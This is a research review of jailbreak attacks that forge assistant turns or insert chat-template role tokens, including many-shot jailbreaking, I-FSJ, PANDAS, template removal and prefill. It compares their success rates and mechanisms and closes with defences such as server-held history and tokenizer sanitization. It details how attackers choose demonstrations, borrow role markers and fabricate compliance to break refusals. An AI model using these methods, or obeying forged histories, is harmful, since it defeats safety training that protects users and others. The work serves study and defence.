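No training could teach the second policy exactly as written, because a forged history can match a genuine one token for token. A model could learn the simpler policy of rejecting harmful content under the assistant label, no matter who wrote it.

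The paper proposes the hypothesis but doesn't test it. It announces experiments on one of Google's Gemini 2.0 image models and claims a higher success rate than for attacks in the user's turn, but its results are a few sample images, with no success rates, comparison figures or ablations (tests that remove one part of the attack at a time). The discussion section contains only the words "Work in progress".

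A high success rate wouldn't confirm the hypothesis that assistant text weighs more. As in the Context Compliance Attack, the user's last message only tells the model to go ahead, so a proper control would put the forged content in an earlier user message instead. In the closest existing comparison, the matched search by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, the assistant's turn had a clear advantage only on Qwen.

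Some indirect evidence comes from a defence that Jiang and colleagues tried on Vicuna in 2024. They fine-tuned the model on examples of two attacks, one that starts the model's answer with an agreement and one that removes the chat template. After 20 passes through the data, the attack success rate, as judged by a trained model, fell from 89% to 2% for a stock agreement and from 89% to 6% for one tailored to each request. The model's MT-Bench score also dropped, from 6.28 to 6.02.

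So a model can learn from training examples to reject the opening words of its own answer, as we would expect if the hypothesis were true. But the same training also cut the success of the attack without a template from 40% to 0%, and that attack contains no assistant text. Extra training can remove a weakness whatever its cause, so this result is little evidence about asymmetry in particular.

### The assistant's past as evidence of its future

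A model's earlier answers can influence its next one even if it doesn't treat them as reliable. If the assistant has already answered in two couplets, a third is a reasonable prediction, even if the model doesn't otherwise favor couplets for explaining things.

The power law in many-shot jailbreaking is the best evidence for this claim. A single earlier act of compliance can also have a large effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues that placed a scripted act of compliance before an objectionable request. With GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, the share of requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 33% to 66%.

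The beginning of a model's own reasoning can have a similar effect. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it learned to reason from the larger model's output. The researchers gave the model different opening sentences from its own reasoning and let it continue from each. For the prompts they studied, the opening sentence largely determined whether the model refused. The same sentences produced broadly similar outcomes in another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

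But sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes, which should not happen if the model were treating them as evidence of what the assistant intends. The researchers suggest instead that both models learned from their teacher model to associate particular openings with refusal. These sentences are also part of the turn in progress, where the pressure to continue coherently is probably greater than after a finished turn.

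Jiang and colleagues measured how the opening words of an answer affect the rest. They supplied between zero and nine tokens of a harmful answer, and the probability of that answer rose with each addition. Part of such a rise may be arithmetic. For an answer of T tokens of which the attacker supplies the first k,

P(y₁ … y_T) = P(y₁ … y_k) · P(y_{k+1} … y_T | y₁ … y_k)

The first factor on the right can't exceed 1, so the remaining tokens are always at least as probable as the whole answer was. Even a model with no tendency to stay consistent would therefore show some increase.

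On the evidence account, the assistant label matters only because it identifies whose behaviour the model is predicting. A dialogue pasted into a user message should therefore be as good evidence as genuine assistant turns if it identifies the assistant just as clearly. This fits the results on Claude 2.0, where changing the labels left the slope about the same. The account needs a further assumption to explain why genuine tags worked much better on Llama-3.1-8B, such as that the model treated the quoted assistant as possibly a different one.

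### Arguments credited to the model

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim about persuasion more directly. It measures how often models abandon a correct answer when they read an argument for a wrong one, using 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

They first had each model write arguments of one, three, five and ten sentences for the wrong options. In a new session, the same model answered the question normally. If it answered correctly, the researchers showed it one of its arguments and asked again. One version of the prompt presented the argument without an author. The other added a note that the model had produced this reasoning in a separate earlier session, when asked the same question. These are the shares of correct answers that each model changed:

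| Model | No author given | Credited to the model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

Crediting the model raised the share of changed answers by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The share rose on all seven models, but the average increase drops to 3.2 points without the two smallest Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B's share had almost no room to rise because the model already changed nearly every answer.

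Besides naming an author, the note indicates that the model once argued for a different answer to the same question, which is a reason to doubt the current one. No version attributes the argument to someone else, such as a teacher or another model, so any named author might have had a similar effect.

The experiment also differs from a fabricated turn. The prompt states who wrote the argument, but the chat template does not mark it as the assistant's. The model had written the argument in both versions, whereas an attacker's text usually comes from elsewhere. Nikeghbal and colleagues also tested arguments by other models without naming an author, and these changed about as many answers on average as the model's own. A model's own writing therefore seems to have no general advantage when it isn't identified as such. The experiment also measured wrong exam answers, which may have little in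 common with decisions to refuse.

The results even count against the idea that assistant text carries special weight. When the model read the opposing argument, its own correct answer was already in the conversation as a genuine assistant turn. Models still abandoned that answer between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time, although the argument had no named author.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate the same work more leniently in an assistant turn than in a user turn, especially if they wrote it. Merely telling models that they wrote the work has little effect.

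### Role tokens as a cue to answer

The marker that opens the assistant's turn normally comes immediately before an answer. A model might therefore learn to start answering when it reads this marker, without inferring who wrote the surrounding text. If so, adding such markers to a message works by pushing the model towards producing an answer rather than by impersonating the assistant.

This would explain why role tokens help even when the forged text contains no assistant turn, as in the agent attacks by Chang and colleagues. It could also explain why I-FSJ, the improved few-shot method, works better with role tokens in its demonstrations.

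A cue to answer can't be the whole explanation, however, because every direct request already ends with the marker for the assistant's turn, and models still refuse most harmful requests. A refusal is also an answer, so the cue would have to favour compliance over refusal to cause a jailbreak. It might do so because extra markers in the middle of a message suggest that the model has already agreed to answer, but this explanation again depends on how the model understands the conversation.

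The words after the marker also affect how often the attack succeeds. Jiang and colleagues used the same marker each time and started the answers of two older Claude models with either a stock agreement or one tailored to the request. As scored by the trained judge, the stock version succeeded 8.5% of the time on Claude 2.1 and the tailored version 83%. On Claude 3 Opus, the stock version did better, at 24% compared with 11% for the tailored one.

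Researchers could separate the assistant marker's effect as a cue from the effect of who appears to be speaking. They could insert the marker into a prompt with no assistant text after it, or follow it with an obvious quotation from someone else. If the cue account is correct, harmful answers should become more common in both cases.

### Refusal that depends on the template

The other rival explanation is that refusal may depend on the chat template's tokens, because developers use conversations in that template to train models to refuse. An attack that disturbs those tokens could weaken refusal without making the model give assistant text any extra weight.

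Jiang and colleagues tested this on models from 2023 and 2024, in the same study that introduced the name ChatBug for weaknesses that come from chat templates. They sent harmful requests in the normal template, with no template tokens at all, and in the template of a different model. These are the success rates according to the trained judge:

| Model | Normal template | No template | Vicuna's template | OpenAI's ChatML template |
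|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 4% | 40% | – | 38% |
| Mistral | 23% | 56% | 5% | 9% |
| Llama-2 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-3 | 0% | 50% | 2% | 0.2% |

Removing the template, including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, made harmful answers more common on all four models, so the models evidently didn't need that marker to produce harmful text. Without a template, a chat model may go back to continuing text as a base model does.

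Replacing Llama-3's template with a foreign one, by contrast, left the model almost as safe. The share of its answers without a stock refusal phrase was 65.4% with no template but only 1.2% and 1.3% with the two substitutes. Mistral gave fewer harmful answers in a foreign template than in its own. For these two models, refusal seems to depend on recognizing a conversation, not on the exact tokens. But a foreign template gave Vicuna little protection and GPT-3.5 none. On GPT-3.5, the success rate was 77% with no template and 78% with Vicuna's.

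A disturbed template may therefore help explain attacks that use unusual markers typed into a user message, but it can't explain attacks that forge an assistant message in client-supplied history, because there the template is intact and every marker is genuine.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, propose a version that could cover this case too. They look at the template region between the user's instruction and the model's answer, which in the earlier notation is

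e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations depend on everything before them. Leong and colleagues argue that models rely too heavily on information gathered in this region when deciding whether to refuse. They report that this pattern is widespread among safety-trained models and makes them vulnerable to jailbreaks. They also report that detaching the safety mechanisms from the region is a promising defence.

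On this account, an invented answer could weaken refusal by changing the information that the final template tokens gather from the conversation, even though the tokens stay the same. This would fit the shift that Chen and colleagues found at the end of a harmful request, where activations moved towards those for harmless requests. But user text can also change what these tokens gather. The account allows assistant text to have more influence, but doesn't explain why it would. Researchers could look for a difference by placing the same sentence under the user and assistant labels and comparing the activations in the final template region.

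### Refusals in the history

If compliant answers in the history encourage compliance, refusals might encourage refusal. The explanations differ on whether this should happen:

| Explanation | Expected effect of an earlier refusal |
|---|---|
| The model relies on assistant text | More refusals, if it treats the refusal as a policy to follow |
| The model rarely scrutinizes assistant text | None by itself |
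| The assistant's past is evidence of its future | More refusals, mainly of similar requests |
| Arguments credited to the model persuade it more | More refusals, if the earlier one gave reasons |
| Role tokens are a cue to answer | None, because the same marker comes before refusals and answers |
| Refusal depends on template tokens | None if only the tokens matter, but possibly more refusals if the final region gathers information from the history |

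*Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues from example conversations that refusals and safety warnings in the history make a model more likely to refuse later requests. Jordan also cites a study in which attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall but only 6.6% of those that began with a refusal. Those figures don't show that the early refusals made the attacks fail, because a conversation that starts with a refusal may contain a more obviously harmful request or involve a more cautious model. The experiments with invented refusals by Chen and colleagues and by Anil and colleagues are better evidence, but their results were mixed.

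Jordan's own experiment compared responses to the same request with and without an earlier refusal. It used 60 mildly controversial questions, each asking for a negative opinion about one institution. In the refusal condition, the model first received a much more extreme request about a different topic, such as ranking every institution of a certain kind and calling anyone who disagrees a fool. After refusing, the model received one of the 60 questions. Nine models each answered every question ten times, and an answer counted as compliant only if two other models agreed that it was.

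The unrelated refusal significantly reduced compliance on five of the nine models, by 12 to 31 percentage points. It increased compliance by 17 points on Claude Opus 5 and by 11 points on Opus 4.5. When the refused request was a larger version of the same question, compliance rose from 29% to 66% on Opus 5 and fell from 25% to 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Jordan explains this as the model staying consistent with its own previous turn. A refusal sets a policy of a certain scope, which the model then follows. After declining to rank institutions as an objective fact, the model can still give a hedged opinion without contradicting itself. Providing a smaller portion of something it has refused to provide would still contradict the refusal. A separate test used requests from publicly available safety benchmarks, which mostly asked for usable content such as instructions. No model became significantly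 more compliant after a refusal, and Opus 5 became 13 points less compliant.

This reading is plausible, but it rests only on the models' answers, and a control condition complicates it. When the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, compliance with the later question fell on all nine models, by 18 points on average. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. The reported drop on Haiku after an unrelated refusal is 30.5 points, which is larger than the 29.8% baseline, so that figure must use a different baseline or contain an error. Either way, a harmless answer reduced Haiku's compliance about as much as a refusal did, so the drop after a refusal may have little to do with refusing.

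The same control is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the evidence account, which predicts that one answered question makes the next answer more likely. The account can still hold if the model learns from the manner of the earlier answer. A neutral, factual reply is evidence of an assistant that sticks to facts, and such an assistant would be less likely to pick the worst institution of its kind.

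The models wrote the refusals in this experiment themselves, and the wording varied between models. Opus 5 ended 90% of its refusals of the larger request with an offer to do something else, compared with 66% for Haiku 4.5. Models complied more often later when the offer covered the smaller request, but the association disappeared once Jordan accounted for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the larger one. Jordan suggests planting the same fabricated refusal with and without such an offer to test whether the offer itself has an effect, as the Context Compliance Attack assumes.

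A model can refuse a request and still carry it out later in the same conversation. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, measures how often this happens with dangerous requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models later complied after at most 10% of their initial refusals, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. The benchmark doesn't compare these conversations with ones that had no earlier refusal, so refusing may still have made later compliance less likely.

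### Which claims have direct tests

Researchers have directly tested whether crediting an argument to a model makes it more persuasive, but they used exam answers with a stated author. For the claim that past answers are evidence of future ones, researchers have found that the effect grows with the number of compliant answers, but they haven't yet shown how much of it depends on the assistant label. Jordan's experiment directly tests genuine refusals, and its results differ by model.

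The template explanation has better support than the cue explanation because Jiang and colleagues removed and replaced the template while keeping the request the same. No one has yet tested the cue explanation by changing the marker while keeping the apparent speaker the same.

No study has directly tested whether a model relies on assistant text because it was safe in training, or whether safety training neglects such text. Both claims are about the effects of training data. Studies by Ackerman and Panickssery and by Jiang and colleagues changed that data and made their models more resistant, but neither isolated the effect of the assistant label. Doing so would require training only one of two copies of a model to reject harmful assistant text, then comparing how each copy responds to the same words under the user and assistant labels.

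## How improved few-shot attacks came to need fewer examples

Many-shot jailbreaking needs a long context window. The longest prompts given to Claude 2.0 had nearly 70,000 tokens, while Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, has a context window of only 4,096. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) developed I-FSJ (improved few-shot jailbreaking) to get a similar effect with one to 32 examples. They tested it on models from 2023 and 2024, and follow-up studies in 2025 used models released by the end of 2024, so none of the success rates cover newer models. The method still matters for the question of role because it puts role tokens where no real conversation has them.

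### A pool, a marker and a search

I-FSJ combines a pool of demonstrations, role tokens inside the demonstrations, and a search that decides which demonstrations to use.

To build the pool, Zheng and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a model with weak safety training, answer the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test collection. They used the same pool against every model. They then took the target model's own marker for the end of the user's message, which normally comes just before an answer, and inserted it between each request and its answer and between the steps of the answer.

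The search swaps demonstrations in and out, and keeps a change if it makes the first word of a compliant answer more probable. For a request q and a pool D, it tries to minimize

L(d₁, …, dₙ) = −log p(w | d₁ ⊕ … ⊕ dₙ ⊕ q)

where each dᵢ is a demonstration from D and w is the word that should open the answer. This is the NLL of a single token.

A caller who wants verse could use the same idea. If they had several hundred couplets but room for only four in the prompt, they would pick the four that make the model most likely to start its answer about bees with "O". After that opening, verse is a more natural continuation than prose. I-FSJ uses the same effect as a prefill, except that the model produces the opening word itself.

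The search needs the model's output probabilities, which anyone who runs an open model can read. I-FSJ shortens the prompt but needs many more attempts to find it. On Llama-2, a successful jailbreak took an average of 88 queries for requests from AdvBench and 159 for those from HarmBench, another collection. The search chooses whole demonstrations and never edits their wording, so the prompt remains mostly ordinary language. A filter that rejects improbable text, which catches many automatically generated jailbreaks, had no effect on the success rate.

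### What each part contributed on Llama-2

With eight plain demonstrations, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 0%, whether or not Zheng and colleagues used the search. With role tokens, a trained judge found these rates:

| Demonstrations | Role tokens, random choice | Role tokens and search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 58% |
| 4 | 26% | 96% |
| 8 | 38% | 96% |

A request counts as answered here if any of three attempts worked. On average, an attempt succeeded 25% of the time with eight randomly chosen demonstrations and 93% of the time with four selected ones.

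The search and the role tokens depend on each other. The search can only exploit differences between demonstrations, so it probably helps little if the model is almost certain to refuse after every demonstration without role tokens. Role tokens alone were also unreliable. On HarmBench, eight randomly chosen demonstrations with role tokens succeeded on only 1% of requests, and adding the search raised this to 92%. On models with weaker safety training, such as OpenChat-3.5 and Qwen1.5-7B, either one alone was enough for a success rate of nearly 100%.

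Selection matters most when there are few demonstrations. With two, the success rate rose from about 25% to 62% as the pool they were selected from grew. With eight, a pool of just 32 gave more than 90%. Removing similar requests from the pool lowered the eight-shot rate only from 96% to 94%, so the model wasn't simply copying their answers.

In a separate comparison, Zheng and colleagues shortened the demonstrations to about 64 tokens so that more would fit. Plain demonstrations scored 0% with 8, 16 and 32 examples, and 92% with 64. Eight examples with role tokens and no search scored 88%. By this measure, role tokens alone replaced about seven-eighths of the examples. Under the power law for many-shot attacks, this reduction could come from a lower intercept, a steeper slope or both, and the success rates don't show which.

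The size of the reduction in examples is less certain than these figures suggest. An earlier few-shot attack called ICA reportedly reached 58% on Llama-2 with ten plain examples, yet the reimplementation by Zheng and colleagues scored zero with 32. ICA's demonstrations were unpublished, so Zheng and colleagues used demonstrations from the I-FSJ pool. If those were poor plain examples, the comparison would overstate how much the role tokens help.

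The researchers also tried a defence that adds refusals to the conversation history, using the template's genuine turns. Four refusals cut the success rate of attacks with two selected demonstrations from 58% to 16%, but had no effect on attacks with eight, which still succeeded 96% of the time. The eight irregular examples of compliance thus influenced the model more than the four properly formatted refusals.

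### More examples for Llama-3

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released in 2024, needed more examples. These are the average success rates of single attempts, as scored by the trained judge:

| Demonstrations | Role tokens, random choice | Role tokens and search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 24% |
| 16 | 8% | 71% |
| 32 | 9% | 80% |

With 32 plain demonstrations, the rate was 7% without the search and 13% with it.

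The random demonstrations probably had almost no effect, despite the rates of about 8%. A check for stock refusal phrases scored the same answers at 0–1%, so nearly all of them contained a refusal. Either the judge made mistakes or the model refused and then gave some harmful content. The judge's rate also hardly changed between 8 and 32 demonstrations. On Llama-3, role tokens therefore seem to have contributed almost nothing until the search chose the demonstrations.

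### Borrowed markers on GPT-4

OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4's template, so Zheng and colleagues tried markers from open models on a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. They picked the one that did most to make the desired answer probable. The table compares it with ordinary line breaks in the same positions:

| Demonstrations | Search | Line breaks | Borrowed marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 40% | 60% |
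| 1 | Yes | 64% | 84% |
| 2 | No | 44% | 58% |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | 86% |

The borrowed marker raised the success rate by 14 to 20 percentage points. Much of the success came from a long set of instructions in the prompt, adapted from an earlier jailbreak. One randomly chosen demonstration with line breaks already succeeded on 40% of requests.

A marker from one model doesn't always work on another. On Llama-2, eight selected demonstrations scored 94% with the correct marker but 0% with Qwen1.5's. Llama-2's own marker for the start of a user message scored only 6%. The attack on GPT-4 may have worked simply because GPT-4 learned the marker's function from the prompt, not because it is sensitive to role tokens in general. The most successful marker was a closing tag that the prompt already used to mark the end of each demonstration.

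### An answer cue, a pattern or a mistaken author

The placement of the role tokens in I-FSJ makes it doubtful that the attack works mainly by making the model take the harmful answers for its own. In a genuine conversation, the token that I-FSJ inserts ends a user message. If a model applied the template strictly, a token after the first step of an answer would turn that step into user text, and each later step would be a reply to the one before it. The extra tokens therefore make the conversation less like one in which the assistant has written a complete answer.

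When they designed the attack, Zheng and colleagues suspected instead that a model tends to start generating after the marker (the answer-cue hypothesis). On this view, the demonstrations teach the model to produce harmful text in response to a cue that already prompts it to generate. The failures on Llama-2 fit this hypothesis, since neither the Qwen marker nor the marker for the start of a user message normally comes before a Llama-2 answer.

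Another possibility is that the model learns a pattern from the prompt. If one marker repeatedly precedes the same word, the model may predict that word the next time the marker appears. Llama-2's prompt always ends with its genuine marker, so a pattern built on that marker, unlike one built on Qwen's, applies where the answer begins. This would also explain the GPT-4 result, because the researchers' prompt for that model ended with the borrowed marker. A cue learned in training explains that result less well, unless the borrowed marker resembled something in GPT-4's training.

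Llama-2's response to well-formed history suggests the same thing. It resisted the Context Compliance Attack, which uses a convincing assistant turn, but complied when given an irregular dialogue with repeated markers. This comparison isn't conclusive because the attacks differ in many other ways. The Context Compliance Attack uses one exchange and no search, and I-FSJ with two demonstrations also scored 0% without a search.

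Mistaken authorship could still contribute. The model might take text after the correct marker, but not after a foreign one, as the assistant's answer, which would also fit the Llama-2 results. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the marker between request and answer separately from the markers between steps. If the attack needed only the marker between request and answer, authorship would remain a plausible explanation. If the markers between steps accounted for most of the effect, a cue or a pattern would be more likely. A role probe could also show whether these extra markers raise or lower the assistantness of the steps.

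### The first word without the examples

Hua and Wei (2025), in *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking*, argue for the pattern account. They suggest that under I-FSJ the model first imitates the pairing of marker and opening word, then learns the harmful behaviour from the content of the demonstrations.

They tested the first stage by adding a repeated marker-and-word pattern to the request, without demonstrations. They sampled 16 answers to each of 50 requests. In the table, the first percentage is the share of all answers that were harmful, and the percentage in brackets is the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

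| Prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern, no demonstrations | 0% (0%) | 0.3% (2%) |
| Shorter pattern, no demonstrations | 0% (0%) | 2.4% (34%) |
| Longer pattern, no demonstrations | 0.3% (4%) | 15.5% (80%) |
| Longer pattern, eight selected demonstrations | 36.1% (90%) | 30.8% (94%) |

On Llama-3, the pattern alone produced harmful answers to most requests, given enough attempts. The prompt contained no invented harmful answers, so the model had no earlier compliance to continue. Llama-2 sometimes wrote the desired first word and then refused, or repeated the pattern without adding any content. It needed demonstrations to comply, as the two-stage account predicts.

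The two kinds of percentage can make the same attack look very different. If every request had a 15.5% chance of success on each attempt, about 93% of requests would succeed at least once in 16 attempts. The actual figure was 80%, so the successes were concentrated on some requests.

Hua and Wei also question how far the original I-FSJ results apply to normal use. In I-FSJ, the user's request is worded like the opening of an agreeable answer, and the demonstrations all answer in numbered steps. Hua and Wei suspect that safety training hadn't covered such prompts. The request's wording further complicates the question of role, because the text in the user's position already sounds like the assistant.

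Hua and Wei switched to ordinary requests framed as hypothetical, used a different opening word and put the marker pattern at the end of the request. They then ran the random search from I-FSJ with shorter demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, Llama-2 gave harmful answers in 0.9% of cases and answered 6% of requests harmfully at least once. With two, the figures were 3.6% and 22%. The original method had averaged 95% with eight. Hua and Wei also ran a smaller search and used a newer judge, so the wording of the request isn't the only possible reason for the drop. But the original success rate evidently depended on more than having eight demonstrations, role tokens and a search.

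Their own search builds the prompt one demonstration at a time instead of improving a random set. With the same pattern and eight demonstrations, it raised the share of harmful answers on Llama-2 from 0.9% to 13.8%. Poorly chosen demonstrations could be worse than none. On Llama-3, the shorter pattern without demonstrations produced harmful answers to 34% of requests, but only 28% with eight random demonstrations written by the model.

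In a comparison that bears on perceived role, Hua and Wei tested demonstrations that Llama-2 had written against ones from Qwen2.5 and Starling-LM. With eight demonstrations, Llama-2 gave harmful answers in 13.8% of cases after its own, 7.4% after Qwen's and 8.5% after Starling's. Llama-3.1 gave harmful answers in 51.9% of cases after its own demonstrations and 35.4% after Llama-2's.

Role confusion would predict this if a model is more likely to treat text in its own style as its own earlier output. Hua and Wei have a simpler explanation, that a model more easily imitates text it already considers probable. When they kept only the Starling demonstrations that Llama-2 found fairly probable, the rate rose from 8.5% to 11.5%, close to the rate with Llama-2's own demonstrations. A stricter filter lowered it to 9.4%, perhaps because the remaining demonstrations were too similar. Llama-2's own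 demonstrations also weren't always the most effective, since Qwen's worked better when only two were used. Without a measurement of assistantness, these results can't show whether the effect comes from familiarity or from the model mistaking the text for its own.

### I-FSJ with up to 128 examples

Ma and colleagues extended I-FSJ to longer prompts as a baseline for PANDAS, their own method for strengthening many-shot attacks. These are the success rates on Llama-3.1-8B for 50 AdvBench requests, counting a request if any of three attempts worked:

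| Demonstrations | Plain many-shot | Extended I-FSJ | PANDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 2% | 18% |
| 16 | 10% | 8% | 44% |
| 32 | 34% | 32% | 58% |
| 64 | 48% | 58% | 74% |
| 128 | 42% | 60% | 62% |

With up to 32 demonstrations, extended I-FSJ had no advantage over plain demonstrations. With 128, it led by nine of the 50 requests. If this were a fair test of I-FSJ, it would not reduce the number of examples needed at the lengths it was designed for.

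However, the version Ma and colleagues describe has a different objective. The original search looks for demonstrations that make a compliant first word more probable, while theirs looks for ones that make a refusing first word, such as "I", less probable. These goals aren't equivalent, because lowering the probability of "I" shifts probability to all other openings, which include refusals such as "Sorry" as well as compliant answers.

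The markers also differed. Ma and colleagues reused those from the 2024 study for newer versions of the same models and used Llama-2's for the rest. Llama-3.1's marker may well have been suitable, since that study included a close predecessor. It included none for GLM-4 or OLMo-2, and a mismatched marker can fail badly, as Qwen's did on Llama-2. The number of search steps also stayed the same when the prompts became much longer, so the search could replace a smaller share of the demonstrations.

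The changes to the method are a more likely explanation for the weak result than greater resistance in Llama-3.1. Its developers had trained it against attacks in long contexts, but Hua and Wei found it less resistant than Llama-3. Using the random search and eight demonstrations from the target model, they got harmful answers in 37% of cases on Llama-3.1 and 9.6% on Llama-3.

### Thanks, corrections and a choice of topics

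PANDAS doesn't use role tokens. It changes the invented conversation in three ways:

- The user thanks the assistant for an answer before asking the next question.
- The assistant refuses a question, the user tells it to try again, and it then complies.
- An automated search chooses how many demonstrations to take from each harmful topic, depending on the topic of the final request.

Ma and colleagues tested each change separately on Llama-3.1-8B, using all 520 AdvBench requests:

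| Method | 32 demonstrations | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain many-shot | 32% | 45% | 42% |
| Thanks | 46% | 52% | 48% |
| Refusal and correction | 41% | 47% | 46% |
| Choice of topics | 43% | 53% | 48% |
| All three | 61% | 74% | 58% |

With all three changes, attacks with 16 demonstrations succeeded 43% of the time, about as often as attacks with 64 or 128 plain ones. The user's thanks strengthen the attack without adding any assistant text, so the user's half of an invented conversation can evidently make compliance more likely too, perhaps by confirming that the assistant's earlier answers were acceptable.

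The gains may be somewhat inflated. Ma and colleagues tried the thanks and corrections in four arrangements, such as in only the first demonstrations or in all of them, and reported the one with the highest success rate, while the plain attack had no comparable options. The benefit also differed between models. With 64 demonstrations, PANDAS raised the success rate from 51% to 99% on OpenChat-3.6, but only from 11% to 13% on Qwen2.5-7B.

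On Llama-3.1, the success rate peaked at 64 demonstrations and then declined. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models make poor use of very long prompts, or that safety training had targeted attacks of particular lengths. On GLM-4-9B, eight plain demonstrations were nearly as effective as larger numbers. These results show that adding examples doesn't always help an attacker. They don't directly contradict the power law, which describes the NLL of a harmful answer and not the success rate.

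When the researchers added a question with an invented refusal as a defence, in the same style as the demonstrations, the plain attack's success rate unexpectedly rose from 2% to 10% with eight demonstrations and from 42% to 48% with 128. These are differences of only four and three requests, but they suggest that an early refusal followed by many compliant answers can become part of a pattern in which the assistant objects at first and then complies.

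In a preliminary test, Ma and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations in successful many-shot prompts for Llama-3.1 and GLM-4, and most of the prompts still worked. This is consistent with the demonstrations adding up as evidence, since their order would then matter little. It fits less well with Hua and Wei's assumption that examples near the end of the prompt have more influence. Hua and Wei's search beat the random search, but it changed both the choice and the order of the demonstrations, so its success doesn't establish that position matters.

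### Attention to earlier examples

Ma and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They averaged these weights over the whole network and divided a 32-shot prompt into its demonstrations. If Sᵢⱼ is the average share of attention that tokens in demonstration i give to demonstration j, then

Rᵢ = 1 − Sᵢᵢ

is the share that goes to all earlier demonstrations. On Llama-3.1-8B, R rose from one demonstration to the next and levelled off at around the 24th. Ma and colleagues suggest that this may explain why more examples help at first and then bring little further gain.

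The rise alone is weak evidence, because later demonstrations simply have more text before them. Suppose all demonstrations are equally long, and every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. Then R is approximately

Rᵢ ≈ (i − 1) ln(i / (i − 1))

This gives 69% for the second demonstration, 93% for the eighth and 98% for the 24th. A model that gives no special weight to earlier examples would therefore show a similar rise and plateau.

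Comparing prompts with and without the changes avoids this problem, because each demonstration is in the same place in the sequence. Adding thanks after every answer increased attention to earlier demonstrations throughout the prompt, including from the final request. Adding one refusal and correction sharply increased this attention in the next demonstration, but the increase then faded. Both results are consistent with the changes making the model rely more on the established pattern.

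The higher attention averages also have a more ordinary explanation. Phrases such as "thanks, that was clear" and complaints about an answer refer to the previous turn, so their tokens would naturally attend to earlier text, which raises the average for the demonstration that contains them. To test whether the increase matters for compliance, researchers could measure attention from the first token of the model's answer, then reduce it and see whether the attack weakens. The averages also combine user and assistant text, so they can't show whether the model draws more on the invented answers than on the questions.

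### How many examples each model needed

The success rates are hard to compare because the studies allowed different numbers of attempts. The table gives the average success rate per attempt where the studies report it.

| Model | Method | Demonstrations | Average attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | I-FSJ | 4 | 93% | 96% in 3 attempts |
| Llama-2-7B | Self-Instruct-FSJ | 8 | 36% | 90% in 16 |
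| Llama-3-8B | I-FSJ | 32 | 80% | Over 90% in 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Self-Instruct-FSJ | 8 | 31% | 94% in 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-Instruct-FSJ | 8 | 52% | 96% in 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain many-shot | 64 | Not reported | 48% in 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Extended I-FSJ | 128 | Not reported | 60% in 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PANDAS | 64 | Not reported | 74% in 3 |

Hua and Wei consider it a weakness of I-FSJ that it may need 32 demonstrations on Llama-3. Their own method can work with eight, partly because it samples more answers. In a single attempt, their eight demonstrations succeed less than half as often as I-FSJ's 32. The shorter prompt may therefore appeal to an attacker who can easily retry, but not to one who has to succeed on the first attempt.

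The number of examples needed also depends on what else the prompt contains. Llama-3 gave some harmful answers with no demonstrations when the request had a long enough marker pattern, and one demonstration was enough for GPT-4 in a prompt full of other instructions. Apart from GPT-4, every model in these three studies had at most about 9 billion parameters. The studies therefore don't show how many examples a large current model would need, or whether role tokens would still reduce that number.

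## Ways to establish who wrote a turn

Some defenses against fabricated turns establish where a turn came from, so that software can reject or relabel text the model never wrote. Others make the model less likely to follow the text without establishing its origin. Only the first kind can detect a forged history with exactly the same tokens as a genuine one, because a server can store information that is not in the token sequence.

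| Route | What can establish the writer | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant field of client-supplied history | History held on the server, or signed history | Reusing harmful answers that the model really gave |
| Dialogue with plain labels in a user message | Nothing more is needed, because the template already marks it as user text | The model may follow the dialogue anyway |
| Role tokens in a user message | Sanitization | The same dialogue with plain or made-up labels |
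| Tool output | Sanitization | Instructions and dialogues in ordinary text |
| Prefill | A server that rejects unfinished assistant turns, or checks that its own model wrote them | Prefill by people who run the model themselves |

### Sanitization at the tokenizer

Sanitization means removing or neutralizing role tokens in text that comes from users or tools. An application can do this during tokenization by encoding each message separately, with reserved tokens switched off, before adding the template's own markers. If someone types the rhyming dialogue with role tokens into a chat box, the typed role tokens become ordinary text and the whole dialogue stays inside one user turn.

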